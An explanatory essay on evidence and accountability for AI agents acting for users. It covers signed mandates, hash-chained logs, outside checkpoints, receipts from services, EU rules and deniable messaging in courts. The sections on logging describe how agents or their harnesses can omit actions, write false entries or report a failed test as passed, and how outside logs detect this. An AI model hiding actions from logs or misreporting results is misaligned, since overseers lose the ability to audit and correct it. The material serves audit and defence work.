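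For Ana, the policy would be "a clinic in the city, at most 250 euros, before Friday". On a desktop computer, the prototype took about 0.35 seconds to make a proof and 0.31 seconds to check it. The proof was 805 bytes. The speed is encouraging, but the prototype does not yet tie a proof to the circumstances of a request.

The payment to the wrong clinic would produce a valid proof. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández state that a commitment to a request is not evidence of the agent's internal intent, and Ana's intent is even further removed from the request. They also identify other gaps. Someone may have encoded the wrong policy, for example by typing 2,500 instead of 250. The software may execute a different request from the one it proved. Circumstances may change between the check and the payment, as when a clinic withdraws the appointment. The proof adds privacy and a reliable check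 on the rules, but it shows no more about intent than an ordinary signed mandate does.

Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about formal methods for proving that an action necessarily falls within the user's original instruction. This could work for "pay invoice 52 from this clinic, 200 euros", which has one precise meaning. It is much harder for "find me somewhere good for my knee", because someone first has to translate the request into formal rules, and the translation can be wrong.

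### What would settle the question

Lawmakers and courts will have to provide part of the answer. Under the EU's 2023 proposal for a new Payment Services Regulation, payment providers would have to prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment, whereas the current rules require proof of authentication (Better Regulation, *Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions*, 2023). In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected the final law to appear in the second half of 2026 and to bind providers from the first half of 2028. If it keeps the proposed wording, a court will eventually have to decide whether a grant to pay any clinic up to 250 euros authorises a payment that the customer did not want. A ruling between a user and an agent's provider would settle who pays for the model's mistake.

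Experiments could test how strongly a signature indicates that the user meant the action. Researchers could have people write down what they want, let agents buy it within signed limits, and count the purchases within those limits that people reject. A low count would not be enough to show that a signature is strong evidence in a dispute, because judges see only the disputed cases. If agents make 2 genuine errors in 1,000 payments and 3 other buyers falsely claim an error, 2 of the 5 disputed payments are real errors, even though all 5 carry valid signatures. Researchers could also put the wrong clinic on approval screens and measure how many people notice. If nearly everyone notices, a signed approval of the particular payment would be strong evidence that the user meant it.

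## Does a signed log show everything the agent did?

Anyone arguing about what Ana meant assumes that somebody knows what her agent did. The main evidence is often a log that the operator's own software writes. The operator can make the log tamper-evident by signing it and chaining its entries together, so that anyone who checks it will notice later changes. But the log may have omitted some of the agent's actions from the start.

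### A chain of four entries

Suppose Ana's agent asks the clinic about a treatment, pays the 200-euro deposit, adds the appointment to her calendar and emails her a receipt. Its software logs these actions in a hash chain. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a number for each entry. To get each "hash", the software multiplies the previous one by 3, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits.

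| Entry | Number | Hash | Number after a change | Hash after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enquiry | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 2. Deposit | 20 | 62 | 30 | 72 |
| 3. Calendar | 35 | 21 | 35 | 51 |
| 4. Receipt | 8 | 71 | 8 | 61 |

If someone later changes the deposit from 200 euros to 300, the number for entry 2 goes from 20 to 30, and every hash from there on changes. The last hash is now 61, but the operator signed 71, so the check fails.

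Now suppose the agent also sent Ana's medical question to an advertising company, and the software never logged it. The log still contains the same four entries, with hashes 14, 62, 21 and 71, and the signature on 71 is still valid. The log has integrity, because nobody has changed its entries, but it is incomplete, because it omits this action.

### Who keeps the last hash

Hash chains protect a log's integrity well against outsiders. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested logs chained with a secret key by editing, deleting, reordering and forging entries, and the check caught all 500 attempts. But the simulated attacker did not have the key, whereas an operator that keeps its own log does. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, warns that someone who controls both the log and the checking can rewrite the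 log from any point and recompute the later hashes. They can also cut off the end. The first two entries of Ana's log form a valid chain by themselves, so a judge who received only those would not know that two more had existed.

The remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries, a record called a checkpoint. Once an outsider holds "four entries, ending in 71", the operator can't shorten or rewrite that part of the log without detection. Checkpoints also stop an operator from keeping two versions and showing one to Ana and the other to the clinic. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this attack on a log of 10,000 events. Each version was a valid chain, so checking one alone could not reveal the attack, but comparing it with a hash published on a blockchain revealed it every time.

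These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses them across the internet. Hashes in large logs are often arranged in a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one "root" hash remains. To prove that Ana's log contains entry 2, the operator supplies that entry, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The proofs stay small as the log grows. Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) reports a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries.

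### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these methods cannot establish that an agent did nothing wrong. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it write their own log and can leave actions out. It also assumes, in their favour, that they never log actions that didn't happen.

Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent sends two approved emails and a third that nobody approved, and its software leaves the third out of the log. The log would look the same if the agent had sent only the two approved emails, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell whether the agent broke the rule. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the entries that the team submitted.

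The auditor can therefore only call the claim undecidable. Disproving it takes less evidence than proving it, because one email that certainly came from the agent is enough if a complete list of approvals has none for it. In Zhao's worked example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The fourth email doesn't prove a violation, because a person may have sent it from the same account, but the auditor would have had no reason to investigate from the agent's log alone.

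The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the agent can act without leaving an entry, but it is useful because it applies to every way of signing the log, including any invented later. It is about certainty, which judges usually don't require. A judge might reasonably believe an operator that has a good reputation and nothing to gain from hiding an email, but would then be trusting the operator, since the signature adds no evidence that the log is complete.

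Zhao recommends that anyone who makes a claim about an agent first state five things that "we log everything" leaves out: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and how an auditor should decide.

### Twenty-eight false records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's harness writes a false log. The harness is the software that passes messages between the AI model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding assistant, and made its harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

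The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. One part copied every message between the harness and the model, and another recorded each program that started and each file that changed. They then compared the two logs to find events the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the outside log, and false or altered entries, which appeared only in the harness's log. This comparison caught all 28 falsehoods.

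The researchers knew in advance what was false in those runs. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules before producing new records with another company's model, then altered one item in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse in a similar test. The AI model that was best at telling altered records from genuine ones noticed 49 per cent of the alterations, and a panel of people noticed 37 per cent.

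Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects any model reply that contains several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap appeared in 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software. The rejected calls never ran, so the log omitted only attempted actions, but those would still matter to someone investigating whether an agent had tried to do something harmful. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

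An outside log is only as independent as whoever runs it. If Ana's operator controls both logs, comparing them can expose a bug or a hijacked agent, but a dishonest operator could rewrite both. The researchers compared their outside log with copies stored by the model's provider, and all 708 calls matched. The outside log has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before telling the model, so the message log also showed a pass. The record of running programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

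These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and in the strictest test the agent could reach outside systems only through the logging program. Ana's agent would need similar confinement while it used her email, calendar, browser and payment accounts, which is harder to arrange.

### Recording an action before it happens

Another approach is to prevent an agent from acting until the log has an entry. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* builds this into its standard for agent nonrepudiation. The definition starts with a rule, D, that says which actions need an entry, such as messages, tool calls or the creation of sub-agents. For every such action that an agent carries out, the log must contain an entry that fixes three things:

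- which agent acted;
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- the action's place in the order of events.

Afterwards, nobody should be able to deny or alter any of these without a checker finding the altered entry. An ordinary hash chain can protect the content and order of the entries it contains, but it cannot ensure that every action D covers has an entry, which the definition also requires.

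The paper calls a log complete "by construction" if no designated action can take effect before its entry is in the log. For instance, if Ana's agent can pay only through a program that writes an entry before releasing the payment, the agent cannot make an unlogged payment. Telling the agent to log its own payments would not be enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could make it skip an entry. K-Veritas, the software that accompanies the paper, records actions at the point where the agent calls its tools. A separate service signs the log but receives only hashes of the entries.

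Like the limits in a signed grant, this protection fails if the agent can act by another route, such as entering Ana's card number on a website. D also has to be broad enough, since a rule that covers only payments would not apply to the message to the advertising company. The paper acknowledges that a compromised operating system can deceive monitoring software that runs on it.

Zhang applies the same approach to agents on a user's own computer, where a small trusted program, PunkGo, checks and records each action. Anyone with full control of the computer could stop the program and rewrite the log, as Ana could on hers. The log would help her supervise her agent, but the clinic would have little reason to accept it as evidence in her favour.

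### Receipts signed by the receiver

The clinic sees every request that reaches it, whatever the agent's software logs. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that services sign receipts for what they receive. In his protocol, Sello, Ana's booking would work like this:

1. **Ana's key goes into the token.** Her agent carries a token that authorises it to act, and the token includes her public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
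2. **The clinic handles the request.** It checks the token, then carries out the booking or refuses it.
3. **The clinic makes a receipt.** The receipt gives the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. The clinic encrypts this with Ana's key and signs the encrypted receipt with its own.
4. **The clinic publishes the receipt.** It goes into a public Merkle-tree log, and independent witnesses sign the root so that the log's operator cannot quietly rewrite it.
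5. **Ana collects it.** Her software asks the log for receipts that match her token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its operator has the clinic's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Only Ana can read a receipt's contents, but anyone can see which service signed it and a hash of the token. If her agent uses the same token with different services, anyone can therefore link her dealings with them. Making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, so the computing time is unlikely to deter services.

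How much a receipt proves depends on who is in dispute. If Ana accuses her operator of hiding a payment, the clinic is an independent witness. If her dispute is with the clinic, the receipt is her opponent's own statement. The receipt would help her if it matched a request for 200 euros and the clinic now demanded 300. But a clinic that planned to cheat her from the start could have issued a false receipt.

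The clinic can also refuse to issue receipts. Ana would then find nothing in the log, just as if her agent had never contacted the clinic. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted Sello and that services have no inherent reason to adopt it. Some may have a reason not to, since a receipt could help a customer sue them. Ana could tell her agent to use only services that issue receipts, but it would currently have none to use.

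If the clinic and her operator collude, they can produce a false receipt that passes every check. Figuera partly answers this by noting that a real transaction often involves several services. A genuine deposit should also have a receipt from the payment processor, so a clinic's receipt without one would look suspicious. This check doesn't help with the medical question, which only the clinic received.

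The log's operator could also cheat by returning only ten of Ana's twenty receipts, and all ten would verify. She could detect this by downloading the whole log, or make the cheating harder by having services publish each receipt in several logs with different operators.

### Records from every side of a transaction

The proposed IETF audit architecture would collect records from the user, the agent and the services it calls. In its first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) describe four types of record. For Ana's booking they might contain the following:

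- **Interaction record:** Ana's instructions, the agent's replies, and anything she approved or refused.
- **Authorization transition record:** a change in what the agent may do, such as Ana allowing it to write to her calendar as well as read it.
- **Delegation record:** a grant from her agent to the payment agent, with its spending limit and expiry time.
- **Action record:** the payment or booking itself, with the time, the agent responsible, the person it acted for and the permission in force.

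All of a task's records share an identifier, and each record also refers to the event that led to it, so an auditor can trace the payment back to Ana's instruction. The clinic separately records the request as it arrived, so an auditor can tell if the agent's records omit the booking. For important actions, an auditing service also signs the records and registers them in a public log.

The draft accepts that an agent's record of itself cannot provide non-repudiation to a third party. It also lists cases it does not solve, such as when a service refuses to record what happened or when all the parties collude. Its main advantage over separate logs is a shared format, because an auditor can't easily compare the agent's records with the clinic's if they use different names for the same event.

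### What an audit trail reveals

A complete record of Ana's agent's work could include her goals and constraints, the options she rejected, and the contents of any files the agent opened. It could also include information about people who never agreed to use an agent. If the agent read an email from Ana's sister to find a free day, the log might contain the sister's plans.

Auditors can check a good deal without seeing all this. A Merkle tree lets the operator show a judge the deposit entry and prove that it was in the log while keeping the medical enquiry hidden. But selective disclosure brings back the problem of omission, because the judge cannot tell whether a hidden entry matters. It might be the message in which the clinic's agent promised a refund. Numbering the entries would at least show how many the operator had withheld, and the judge could then ask an independent expert to read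 those.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to let public logs hold only a hash of each record, with the record itself kept in restricted storage. They also suggest encrypting sensitive details so that only a chosen auditor can read them. As with the checkout hashes in AP2, someone could identify a record by hashing likely versions of it and looking for a match, unless the software adds a long random number to each record before hashing it.

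Even a log of well-protected hashes reveals that something happened at a certain time. The identifier that connects a task's records can also show other companies how large the task was and who took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the identifier when a record leaves an organisation. Only the organisation that replaced the identifier could then reconnect the records, so an auditor would need its help.

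An audit trail can also undo deniability. If Ana's agent asks its question over a deniable channel and the clinic publishes an encrypted, signed receipt for it, Ana could be forced to decrypt the receipt, which is evidence of the exchange. If her operator signs a log of the same messages, anyone who trusts the operator has good evidence of what she asked. To keep medical questions deniable, an agent therefore has to leave them out of such records or keep the records where nobody else can get them.

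### Deleting entries from a permanent log

Data protection law can require an operator to delete personal data, but a tamper-evident log is designed to expose deletions. If the operator removes Ana's medical question from the four-entry chain, the remaining hashes no longer match, and an auditor can't tell whether the operator was obeying the law or hiding evidence.

The operator can avoid this by putting only hashes in the chain and storing the text separately. When Ana asks for deletion, the operator erases the text and the random number it added before hashing. The chain still verifies, and nobody can use the remaining hash to test guesses about what she asked. The operator could also encrypt each entry with a different key and destroy that entry's key to delete it. That works less well in a public log, because someone may have copied the encrypted entry and could read it if they later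 obtained the key or broke the encryption.

Deletion in Sello is all or nothing. Figuera notes that an owner who loses their private key can never read their past receipts again. Ana could destroy her key to make her medical receipts unreadable, but she would also lose her proof of payment.

Deletion also harms anyone who later needs the evidence. If the operator erases the agent's messages after six months and Ana discovers the leak to the advertising company after eight, she can use the remaining hashes to verify a copy that somebody else kept, but not to recreate the text. Operators could keep payment records longer than conversations, and preserve particular entries once a dispute begins.

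### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging but not signatures. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ..." throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use and notice substantial changes to it. For certain biometric identification systems, they must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not mention hash chains, tamper evidence or a separate record kept by a second party.

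The duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does, and one that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, so Ana's operator may have no logging duty under this article.

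Providers subject to the duty must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* mentions data protection law in particular, so the six-month minimum does not automatically override a duty to delete. datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* explains that organisations using high-risk systems have a similar duty to keep logs.

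Technical standards may require more. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval. A separate IETF draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but it creates no legal duty. Its minimum list of fields leaves out details such as the recipient of an email, so a log could meet that minimum without showing that Ana's medical question went to an advertiser.

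## Does deniability hold up in courts and in real systems?

Logs that Ana could use as evidence against her operator can also be used against her when she wants to deny something. Suppose the clinic shows a judge a question about addiction treatment and says Ana's agent sent it. Her agent and the clinic's used a deniable protocol, and Ana says her agent never asked the question. Researchers have used court records and experiments to study whether anyone would believe such a denial.

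### Court cases that relied on WhatsApp messages

WhatsApp uses Signal's protocol for conversations between two people, so its messages are deniable in the cryptographic sense. Collins and colleagues searched a public database for Swiss criminal decisions in French or Italian that mentioned WhatsApp, and found 341 outside the federal courts. In 140 of these, the court used WhatsApp messages as evidence. A party disputed the messages in two of the 140 cases. The judges accepted them both times, and nobody mentioned deniability.

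In one of the disputed cases, a woman said that someone might have altered the messages or the sender's name. The judges found this "far from convincing". They refused to have the phones examined, because the result would have been the same even with proof that she had not sent the messages. In the other, a man said that someone had impersonated him from a new phone number. The judges concluded from the content of the messages that only he could have written them.

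The results in the United States are similar. Yadav, Gosain and Seamons (2023), in *Cryptographic Deniability*, retrieved 228 cases, of which 155 used WhatsApp messages as evidence. The messages were strong enough to decide the case in 79 of these and were supporting evidence in the other 76. No court rejected them as forgeable, and no defendant argued that they were cryptographically deniable. One defendant argued that WhatsApp messages were unreliable because of hacking, and the court left that to the jury. In another case, an analyst recovered messages from the defendant's phone that were nearly identical to the recipients' screenshots.

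These surveys show that using a deniable protocol has not, by itself, made courts more cautious. They do not show that the argument from deniability fails in court, because nobody tried it. They also cannot show how many of the messages were genuine. If almost all were, the courts were right to accept them, and most defendants had little to gain by disputing messages that were also on their own phones.

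### What mock jurors and app users believe

Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues, in *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?*, asked 1,200 Americans to imagine that they were jurors in a governor's bribery trial. The evidence was a screenshot of a chat in which the governor seemed to agree to sign a bill for money. In the first of two surveys, the researchers divided 600 people into six equal groups:

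- One group heard only the defence's claim that the screenshot was fake.
- Two groups also heard that expert cryptographers had found no proof of who wrote the message. One version used technical terms and the other used plain language.
- Three groups heard that the governor had to use an app in which anyone could edit any message. One of these groups saw a fake chat made with the app, another could try the editing tool, and the third heard that the governor's staff routinely sent fake messages as a precaution.

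Sixty-six per cent of those who heard only the denial thought the governor had definitely or probably taken the bribe, and 5 per cent thought the governor probably had not. At most 29 per cent believed the accusation in the other groups, including 13 per cent of those who could try the tool. Collins and colleagues report that 71 per cent voted guilty after hearing only the denial, compared with at most 26 per cent in the other groups. Almost everyone who was undecided voted to acquit.

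The second survey, with 200 people in each of three groups, confirmed that trying the tool was more persuasive than hearing from experts in plain language. Trying the tool was not significantly more persuasive than learning that it existed and seeing an example.

About 70 per cent of participants had faked a screenshot or thought they could, yet most still believed the one they were shown until the defence gave them a specific reason to doubt it. Ten per cent of the people who heard a bare denial said it made the accusation more convincing. The effect would probably differ in size in a real trial, where jurors also hear witnesses and learn where the evidence came from.

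Yadav and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation with 664 Americans. Participants imagined that Alice told them Bob had been speaking badly of them, and rated their trust in the claim from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who Alice is | Alice only says it | Alice shows a screenshot | Alice shows the chat in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trustworthy | 7.94 | 9.06 | 9.33 |
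| An acquaintance | 5.93 | 7.80 | 8.31 |
| Someone untrustworthy | 3.60 | 5.93 | 6.65 |

Showing a chat made people trust Alice a good deal more, and the increase was largest when she was untrustworthy. If people had treated chats as deniable, showing one would have made little difference. How much the chat increased people's trust was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how easy they thought it was to forge one.

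Chats even affected what people believed about themselves. Participants imagined being told by someone untrustworthy that they owed $50 for a dinner they did not remember. The average trust rating was 4.48 when the person only made the claim, and 7.67 when the person showed a chat in which the participant seemed to admit the debt.

This makes Ana's denial harder and also puts her at risk. If the clinic invents a message from her agent, many people will believe it. If her agent had always signed its messages, the missing signature would be a reason to doubt the forgery, but with a deniable protocol people don't have that reason.

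Most people Yadav and colleagues surveyed did not want deniability. Asked which properties they wanted in their online communication, 60.2 per cent chose only non-repudiation, 12.7 per cent only deniability, 4.5 per cent only anonymity, and the rest a combination. However, 42 per cent described a situation in which deniability had been at least somewhat important to them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier questions about verifying senders may have influenced these answers.

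A survey of the general public is also weak evidence about the people who may need deniability most. Collins and colleagues cite interviews with activists in the Sudanese revolution, some of whom put decoy messages on their phones in case the authorities arrested them.

### A judge who can examine the device

In the usual definition of deniability, the judge sees only the cryptographic record of a conversation. Collins and colleagues propose a more realistic test, in which the accuser hands over a phone or computer. The judge, J, also sees whatever data the messaging server discloses and any relevant context, such as testimony. The system is deniable if a simulator could have produced equally convincing evidence without the supposed sender:

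|Pr[J(real device, real server data, context) = 1] − Pr[J(simulated device, simulated server data, context) = 1]| ≤ ν

As before, J outputs 1 when the evidence seems real. Here, though, ν represents how much doubt should lead the judge to side with the accused, and it need not be close to zero.

The simulator also faces the accuser's practical limits. If the accuser could edit anything on the device, so can the simulator. If the accuser could only use the app in the normal way, the simulator has to get the forged message delivered through the app. Signal fails the test under that second condition, for a different reason in each of its two ways of sending messages:

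- **Normal sending.** The sender's app logs in to Signal's server, which attaches the sender's identity to the encrypted message before passing it on. If the server is honest and the recipient's app shows a message from Ana, it came from Ana's account. The simulator cannot log in as Ana.
- **Sealed sender.** This option, which is on by default between mutual contacts, hides the sender from the server. The sender encrypts a certificate together with the message. Signal has signed the certificate, which contains the sender's identity and an expiry date, and the recipient's app checks it. To forge a message from Ana, the recipient needs one of her current certificates, which normally means that she recently wrote to the recipient or an accomplice.

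The recipient could instead change the messages stored on the device. Collins and colleagues found that doing this in Signal took basic technical knowledge on a desktop computer and advanced knowledge on a phone. Ana could therefore plausibly accuse a security engineer of forging a chat, but probably not a receptionist, who is less likely to have the skills.

An agent changes this part of the analysis in Ana's favour, because the clinic's agent keeps its messages on a server, and the clinic's technical staff or contractors can presumably write whatever they like in its database. But the test also covers data held by other parties, and agents leave much more data with other parties than phones do.

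The model is limited because it assumes that both sides follow the protocol honestly and lets the analyst decide what evidence the judge sees. If the analyst leaves out a log that would have exposed a forgery, the model can make a false record look genuine.

### Letting everyone edit their messages

Collins and colleagues argue that messaging apps should either provide deniability that works in practice or stop claiming to offer it. For Signal, they propose a button that lets users change, add or delete any message stored on their own device, including messages from other people. The app would alter its database without recording the change. It would also warn users whose edits contradicted the last connection time held by Signal's server, which a judge might obtain.

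The button would make deniability available to more people. A rich defendant can now hire a cryptographer to explain that a chat may be fake, but most people cannot. With the button, Ana could point out that anybody can forge a message in seconds, an argument close to the defence that worked best on the mock jurors.

Rajendran, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Deniable Encrypted Messaging*, modified Signal's Android app so that users could edit a message's text, sender, date and time on their own phone without changing the other person's copy. The researchers had 35 university students try it in an imagined dispute between roommates over rent. The students found it easy to use but disagreed about when deniability was desirable, and generally said it would not lead them to switch apps.

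The button would also make it easier to frame people and harder for victims to prove that they had received threats. Collins and colleagues acknowledge both problems but reply that messages are usually only part of the evidence. That reply is weaker when a victim has no evidence except the messages.

For agents, an edit button conflicts with the tamper-evident logs that advocates of traceability want. If a clinic regularly gives outsiders checkpoints of its message log, it could still have invented a message before logging it, but Ana would have to claim that the clinic planned the forgery in advance.

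### Is admitting a deniable message a mistake?

Leiken and Park argue that a court can admit a deniable message without deniability having failed. Under US federal rules, the party offering a chat needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the party claims. A witness can usually provide this by testifying that the chat is theirs. The other side can then question the witness, who risks prosecution for lying, and the jury decides what to believe. Leiken and Park repeated Yadav and colleagues' search for more recent cases and found that courts were still admitting deniable messages.

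They compare deniable messages with the disputed letters in the Cold War case of Alger Hiss, who claimed they were forgeries typed on another machine. Experts disagreed, the court let the jury see the letters, and his conviction stood. Lawyers debated the case for years but decided against changing the rules.

The possibility that a message was forged is little evidence that it was. Suppose that 1,000 chats reach the courts in a year and 10 of them are forgeries. Somebody could have forged any of the 1,000, so knowing this doesn't help a judge find the 10. The judge needs a reason to doubt a particular chat, such as a different version on the other person's phone.

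Leiken and Park propose replacing deniability with a broader idea, credibility, which has three elements. The first is how good a forgery has to be to convince the people concerned, which depends on who they are and how closely they will look. The second is how easy such a forgery is to make, including the skill, tools and money it takes. The third is retention, or how long a system keeps messages by default. Keeping messages makes a conversation harder to deny because the recipient can show the original, which takes less effort than forging one.

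Leiken and Park are right that courts should admit these messages, because excluding everything that someone could forge would leave almost no evidence. If deniability fails to protect Ana in court, it will probably be at the next stage, when the jury weighs the message. Jurors would have to remember that chats can be false, and the user studies suggest that many will not unless someone prompts them. Leiken and Park acknowledge that jurors know instinctively that witnesses can lie but may not think of forgery when they see a chat.

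Keeping messages can also help Ana. If the clinic invents a message and she has her own full record of the conversation, her lawyer can show that the clinic's record differs from hers without explaining any cryptography. If her agent deleted everything, she can dispute the message only with her own testimony.

### The copies that operators and tools keep

A deniable protocol protects messages between two agents, but a language model has to read the text to answer it. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company handles Ana's question unencrypted and may store it. Her calendar, email and payment services may also log what her agent did at about the same time. A judge who doubts the clinic's record could compare it with these logs. If her operator's log contains the same question, Ana could deny asking it only by claiming that two unrelated companies had both invented it.

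A company's promise to delete conversations may not be enough, because a court can order the company to keep them. On 13 May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, noted that the order covered temporary chats and outputs sent to business customers through OpenAI's programming interface, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. Other companies' agents can use OpenAI's models through that interface, so the order could affect people who had never used ChatGPT.

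The court refused OpenAI's request to reconsider the order, and a second judge upheld it in June, according to Rubenfeld and Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that on 9 October the court approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's continuing duty to retain logs as of 26 September, but the logs it had already set aside remained preserved. Later that month, OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reported that the Times was still demanding a specific set of user data from April to September.

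The lawsuit was about copyright, and the users whose chats OpenAI had to keep were not accused of anything. A court could also order Ana's operator to keep her agent's messages for a dispute that doesn't involve her. If someone then accused her of asking about addiction treatment, the evidence might still exist long past the date when the operator had promised to delete it.

Deletion can also look suspicious. In one Swiss case that Collins and colleagues read, the judges treated the disappearance of WhatsApp messages from the defendant's phone as further evidence against him. Leiken and Park cite an American court that penalised a company for deleting files after a lawsuit began. Ana would be safer if her agent deleted all its conversations on a fixed schedule than if she chose what to delete after a dispute started.

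### Hardware that can vouch for a conversation

Even if nobody else keeps a copy, the clinic may be able to get proof during the conversation. Many processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying that program, and outsiders can check the signature with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

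Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan (2019) showed how to use this against deniable messages. In simplified form, the attack on Ana's agent would work like this:

1. The clinic runs its messaging software inside the protected area. The program creates the secret keys there and never releases them, even to the clinic.
2. Ana's agent sends its question with a valid MAC. Only her agent and the protected program have the key, and the program was written never to forge a message.
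3. The program signs a statement that it received this text from the holder of Ana's agent's key, and the processor attests that this program made the statement.
4. A stranger checks the attestation and inspects the program's code. The stranger can then conclude that the message came from Ana's agent, or from someone else on her side who had its key.

Normally the clinic could have made the MAC itself, but the hardware prevents that. The stranger still has to trust the manufacturer and believe that nobody has broken the processor's protection.

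On their project page, the Aalto University researchers warn that the spread of this hardware has changed the assumptions behind deniable protocols. The clinic could use the hardware for an innocent reason, such as protecting patients' records from the company that hosts its server. It would then need only a small software change to start certifying messages.

*Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* also describes how attestation can restore deniability against realistic attackers. In principle, Ana's agent could refuse to talk until the clinic's processor attested that its program gives the clinic a copy of the keys. The clinic could then have forged the messages, so a certificate from that program would prove little. But the clinic would have to agree to this, and the agent would have to recognise acceptable programs from every business it contacted.

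The clinic might be able to prove that a message came through a particular server without special hardware. Collins and colleagues point to DECO, a tool that lets a user prove that data received over an ordinary encrypted web connection came from a certain website. If the clinic's agent fetches its messages from a relay server that authenticates senders, it could use such a tool to show that the server listed Ana's agent as the sender of a message. Ana could use the same method to prove what the clinic's website sent her.

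### Do cheap forgeries make denials more believable?

Now that language models can invent plausible conversations, Ana's denial ought to be more believable, but the evidence is mixed.

Reitinger and colleagues ran their surveys in December 2021 and February 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Most participants already knew that they could fake a screenshot, but knowing this made little difference to those who heard only a denial. Yadav and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between beliefs about forgery and trust in chats. On this evidence, general awareness that AI can produce fake text would not help Ana much.

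A demonstration might help more, since mock jurors changed their minds when the defence showed them how easily someone could have forged such a message. Ana's lawyer could now ask a chatbot, in front of the judge, to write a conversation between her agent and the clinic, at almost no cost. But a judge who also has the operator's log is harder to persuade than a mock juror who sees only one screenshot and one demonstration. Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors a disputed agent conversation, then showing some of them a machine-made forgery and giving some a matching log from another company.

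Courts have started to encounter machine-made evidence. In September 2025, a California court threw out a case in which the plaintiffs had presented deepfaked videos of real people as genuine. Leiken and Park think trial scrutiny is fairly likely to expose such fakes, although they expect detection to become harder. They compare deepfakes to photo editing, which most jurors now understand well enough to question a photograph without prompting. Jurors may come to question chats in the same way, but only gradually, as their expectations change.

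How much easy forgery helps Ana also depends on how often people forge messages. If forgeries rose from 10 to 300 in every 1,000 leaked conversations, the buyer of a stolen clinic database would have good reason to doubt an unsigned message. The same doubt would hurt people with genuine evidence, including a patient the clinic's agent had lied to. And if forgeries remained rare among records that a named witness swears to, easy forgery would help Ana much less in court than against an anonymous leak.

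A friend might recognise Ana's own messages by their spelling or jokes, but many agents run on the same model and write in much the same way, so style alone would not connect an agent's question with her. The content still could if, for example, it mentions a knee operation that few people know about. A judge may then conclude that the message came from her side, as the Swiss judges did with the man who claimed that someone had impersonated him.

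### What a deniable agent would need besides its protocol

Ana's agent would first have to avoid signing the same message elsewhere. If it sent its deniable question in a web request with a Web Bot Auth signature that covered the body, the clinic could prove to others that the agent operator's key had signed the encrypted message. That signature would not reveal the text by itself, but it could defeat a claim that no message was sent. The agent would need a connection without such a signature, and might lose access to sites that require one.

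Storage would probably matter more. The agent could run a model on Ana's own device, so that no operator handles the text, or use an operator that deletes conversations as soon as each task ends. Remote attestation could help here by letting her check that the operator's software keeps no copy. Her agent's memory and its tools' logs would also have to stay on her device or be deleted after each task. Otherwise, a search for "addiction clinics" in her browsing history could help show that the message she denied is genuine.

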